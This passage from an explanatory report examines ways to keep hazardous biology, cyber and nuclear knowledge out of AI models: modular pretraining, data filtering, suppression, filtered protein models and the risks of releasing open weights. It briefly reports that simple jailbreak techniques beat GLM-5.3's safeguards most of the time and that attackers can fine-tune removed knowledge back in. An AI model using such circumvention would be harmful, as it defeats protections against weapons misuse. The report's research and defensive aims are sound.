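*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a different approach, which keeps dangerous knowledge in removable parts of the model. During training, text on virology, cybersecurity or nuclear physics mostly updates a small module reserved for that subject. The developer can then switch off any module. In models with up to 5 billion parameters, this worked about as well as filtering, and both methods worked better in larger models.

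A developer could use this method to give a virology laboratory a version of the model with the virology module and everyone else a version without it. The developer could also publish the weights without the dangerous modules and keep the complete model for verified users. Training one modular model cost about a fifth as much as training five filtered ones. But Roland and colleagues tested the method's durability only against an attacker with a small budget, and they expect that a better-equipped attacker could recover some of the knowledge.

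*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combined filtering with active suppression, repeatedly making the model worse at medical text while it learned everything else. A 1-billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as much further training to match an unfiltered model on medical papers as one trained with filtering alone. The removal was much more durable, though this result is again for medicine and a small model.

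The researchers tested all three methods on models smaller than those in *Deep Ignorance*. Developers also say little about what they do in practice. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that several frontier companies mentioned filtering harmful content, but none explained exactly what it had removed or how well the filtering had worked. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, from November 2026, describes removing explicit content and personal data, and leaves filters tailored to "individual harms" for future training.

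### Why knowledge is hard to limit

#### The same text can help and harm

Much of the text that could help an attacker also helps vaccine developers and hospitals, and a filter has to keep or remove it for all of them. Filtering is therefore cruder than a classifier on a closed model, which can allow or block an answer depending on the question and sometimes on who is asking.

The problem is worse for cyberattacks, because hacking depends less on particular facts and more on general programming skill, which few developers would remove from a model's training. Nuclear weapons raise another difficulty, because a developer can filter out public documents on weapon design but can't easily recognise leaked secrets that its staff are not supposed to know.

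Bengio and colleagues observe that filtering seems to limit broad areas of knowledge better than narrow behaviours. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because scientific facts are precise and come from a small share of documents, whereas a tendency to be rude or to go along with harmful requests can arise from almost any text. If they are right, biology is one of the best subjects for filtering, and success there doesn't mean filtering will work elsewhere.

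#### Small errors in a very large collection

According to *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), a developer who filters training data either leaves some dangerous text in or takes some useful text out. In a hypothetical collection of 1 billion documents, of which 1 in 10,000 is hazardous, a filter would have to find 100,000 documents to remove all the dangerous text.

| Hazardous documents caught | Harmless documents wrongly removed | Hazardous documents left | Harmless documents lost |
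|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1% | 10,000 | about 1 million |
| 95% | 1% | 5,000 | about 10 million |
| 99% | 8% | 1,000 | about 80 million |

The same fact may also appear in many places. If it is in n documents and the filter independently catches each with probability d, then:

chance that at least one copy remains = 1 − dⁿ

If a fact appears in 40 documents, a filter with a 95% chance of catching each one would miss at least one 87% of the time. With a 99% chance, it would still miss at least one 33% of the time. One copy may not be enough for a model to learn the fact, but models can learn from surprisingly little text. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up some basic French from short phrases scattered through English documents.

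*Beyond Data Filtering* proposes a method that tolerates labelling mistakes by steering hazardous knowledge into parts of the model that the developer later erases. Knowledge from unlabelled hazardous text tends to end up there too. When the researchers removed biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, the method gave a better trade-off than filtering between removing biology and keeping other knowledge. In larger models, less of the targeted knowledge leaked into the rest of the model.

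#### Working out what is missing

Even a perfect filter might not be enough for a very capable model, which could infer the missing facts from the ones it was allowed to learn. The physicists in Livermore's "Nth Country" experiment worked out a credible bomb design this way, and filtering out everything they used would mean removing much of physics.

A good reasoner can derive a physical principle from other principles, but the result of a particular laboratory experiment is much harder to deduce without doing the experiment. Biology has many facts of this experimental kind. Filtering may therefore remain more effective for biology than for nuclear weapons as models improve, though the small models in these experiments were too weak to test this.

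#### Search tools and supplied documents

Many chatbots can search the web, and users can paste in a paper. To test how filtered models handle information supplied this way, O'Brien and colleagues asked them 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers. The models did well when given the summary containing the answer, even though they had not learned the facts in training.

Circuit breaking made models worse at using hazardous material even when someone supplied it. Combining it with filtering worked better across the tests than either method alone, although no combination withstood all of them.

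O'Brien and colleagues argue that the model may add little, because a person who can search for the missing document could read it without a model. This is only partly convincing, because a filtered model with a search tool could still find the right source for a novice and explain what they would not have understood alone.

For a closed model, the same weakness can be useful. A company could offer everyone a filtered model and give verified biologists a version connected to a library of the papers that were filtered out. It would not need to train a second model, and it could withdraw access to the library at any time.

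#### Who decides what to leave out

The methods for removing weapons knowledge from a model would also work for removing knowledge of a massacre or an opposition party. *Position* (2026), a paper on the misuse of alignment research, warns that filters can suppress information selectively, and that newer ones can remove abstract ideas and viewpoints as well as specific facts. Someone who manipulates public data can also influence other companies' models without those companies knowing.

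A user who gets a refusal knows that something is off limits, but a user of a model trained on filtered data may get a poor answer and have no way to know why. Developers therefore have good reason to publish the categories they filter and the share of text they remove. They can do this without publishing the hazardous documents or the full list of keywords.

### Biology models trained without viral data

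Some AI models are trained on genetic or protein sequences, with little or no ordinary text. Scientists use them to predict how a mutation will affect a protein, or to design new proteins. They are smaller than frontier chatbots, and their makers typically publish the weights, so refusals and account monitoring are of little use. The makers of two well-known models instead left out some training data because of concern that such models could help someone design a more dangerous pathogen. Evo 2's training data excludes the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include humans, other animals and plants, while ESM3-open's excludes a large set of viral proteins.

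*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) tested how well leaving viral proteins out of a model's training data limits what it learns about them. The team, which included researchers from UK AISI and SecureBio, trained protein models of up to 3 billion parameters with and without those proteins. As the models grew, the filtered ones improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins (95% confidence interval 13% to 60%), but 99% as much for other proteins.

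The filter was therefore selective, but its effect was uneven across virus families. One family accounted for more than three quarters of the largest model's loss on one measure, so the average overstates the effect on most other families. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering is moderately effective but not durable.

Leaving out viral data still has some value, because it hardly affects most users and stops people with no machine-learning skills from getting the ability simply by downloading the model. But the people most capable of misusing a specialised biology model are probably also the most capable of altering it. Leaving out the data mainly hurts honest virologists, since a model that is bad at viral proteins is as unhelpful for designing a vaccine as for designing a weapon.

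Makers could instead publish a filtered model and give verified laboratories access to the full one. This would help vaccine researchers, but someone would have to check applicants and secure the full model's weights. Anyone who designed a dangerous sequence would still have to make it, so screening DNA orders would provide some protection whichever model they used.

### Publishing the weights

A developer can't recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them, even if the weights turn out to be "born secret", as Zhang and Henderson suggest they might. The best open models trail the best closed ones by months. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found in July 2026 that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months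 behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, puts the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind.

If the gap stays that long, people could download a model with GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability in the first half of 2027. It might not, because Astra was an unusually large jump. But a government that relies on restricting closed models should plan on having only months to prepare.

#### OpenAI's worst-case test

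A developer can test before release how dangerous an altered copy of a model might become. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in August 2025, by trying to make them as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The altered models did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was below the company's "High" threshold in both areas. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might slightly increase biological capability beyond that of existing open models but did not substantially advance it.

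This is the right kind of test for an open model, because it measures what a hostile user could end up with and ignores refusals that such a user would remove. But OpenAI could find only the worst case that its own staff knew how to produce in 2025, and people will be able to apply later methods to the same weights. Comparing each release with existing open models also lets small increases add up over successive releases.

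#### Chinese open models

The Chinese company Zhipu was less cautious with GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported in September that the model could build complete exploits on its own, about five months after Anthropic had restricted Claude Mythos Preview because of that ability. In the paper's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The paper comes from Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, but CAISI had separately called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

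In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on Chinese open models after a seven-month investigation into why American companies use them. The committees questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The companies used the models for customer assistance, programming and taking inventory, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House* (Smalley, 2026).

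The committees found that companies choose these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best. The committees compare the models with telecoms equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, which Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to replace. Models may be harder to remove than equipment, because people can adapt them, rename them and build them into other products without disclosing where they came from.

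Much of the report concerns dependence on China and the copying of American models, which are different problems from weapons knowledge. But it also warns that the assumption of a safe six-month lead no longer holds in cybersecurity. It cites, as an early sign, break-ins at several large South Korean financial institutions in late September and early October. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. This is evidence that criminals use open models, but it can't establish uplift because we don't know what the attacker could have done without the model.

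#### The case for openness and the case for limits

Open models let outside researchers examine a model in ways that a company's programming interface doesn't allow. O'Brien and colleagues could run their experiment only because they controlled the weights, and they published their models so others could study the effects of filtering. Openness also spreads power more widely, because nobody can switch off a downloaded model for every user at once, the way Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026.

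Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that GLM-5.3's abilities can also help people secure their systems, presumably including small organisations that would not qualify for a company's trusted-access programme. Rescorla argues that open models from trusted developers reduce the danger that people will run models whose developers have trained them to behave maliciously.

The case for limits depends on how bad the worst use could be. If an open model helps someone find a browser flaw, the flaw can be repaired, but neither a pandemic nor the release of a model that contributed to it can be undone. So it is reasonable to be stricter about weights that could seriously help someone make a biological weapon than about weights that are good at finding software flaws. A developer that has filtered its training data and tested altered copies of its model would have a much better argument for release than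 one that has only trained its model to refuse.

American limits alone would not keep such models out of reach. If the United States stopped its own developers from publishing capable models, users who wanted one would have more reason to choose a Chinese model, and American officials have no control over the training data or safeguards of Chinese models. Congress is instead advancing a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI* (2026). The bill would do more for safety if federal support went to developers that filter hazardous biology out of their training data, because filtering is harder for users to undo than safeguards added after training.
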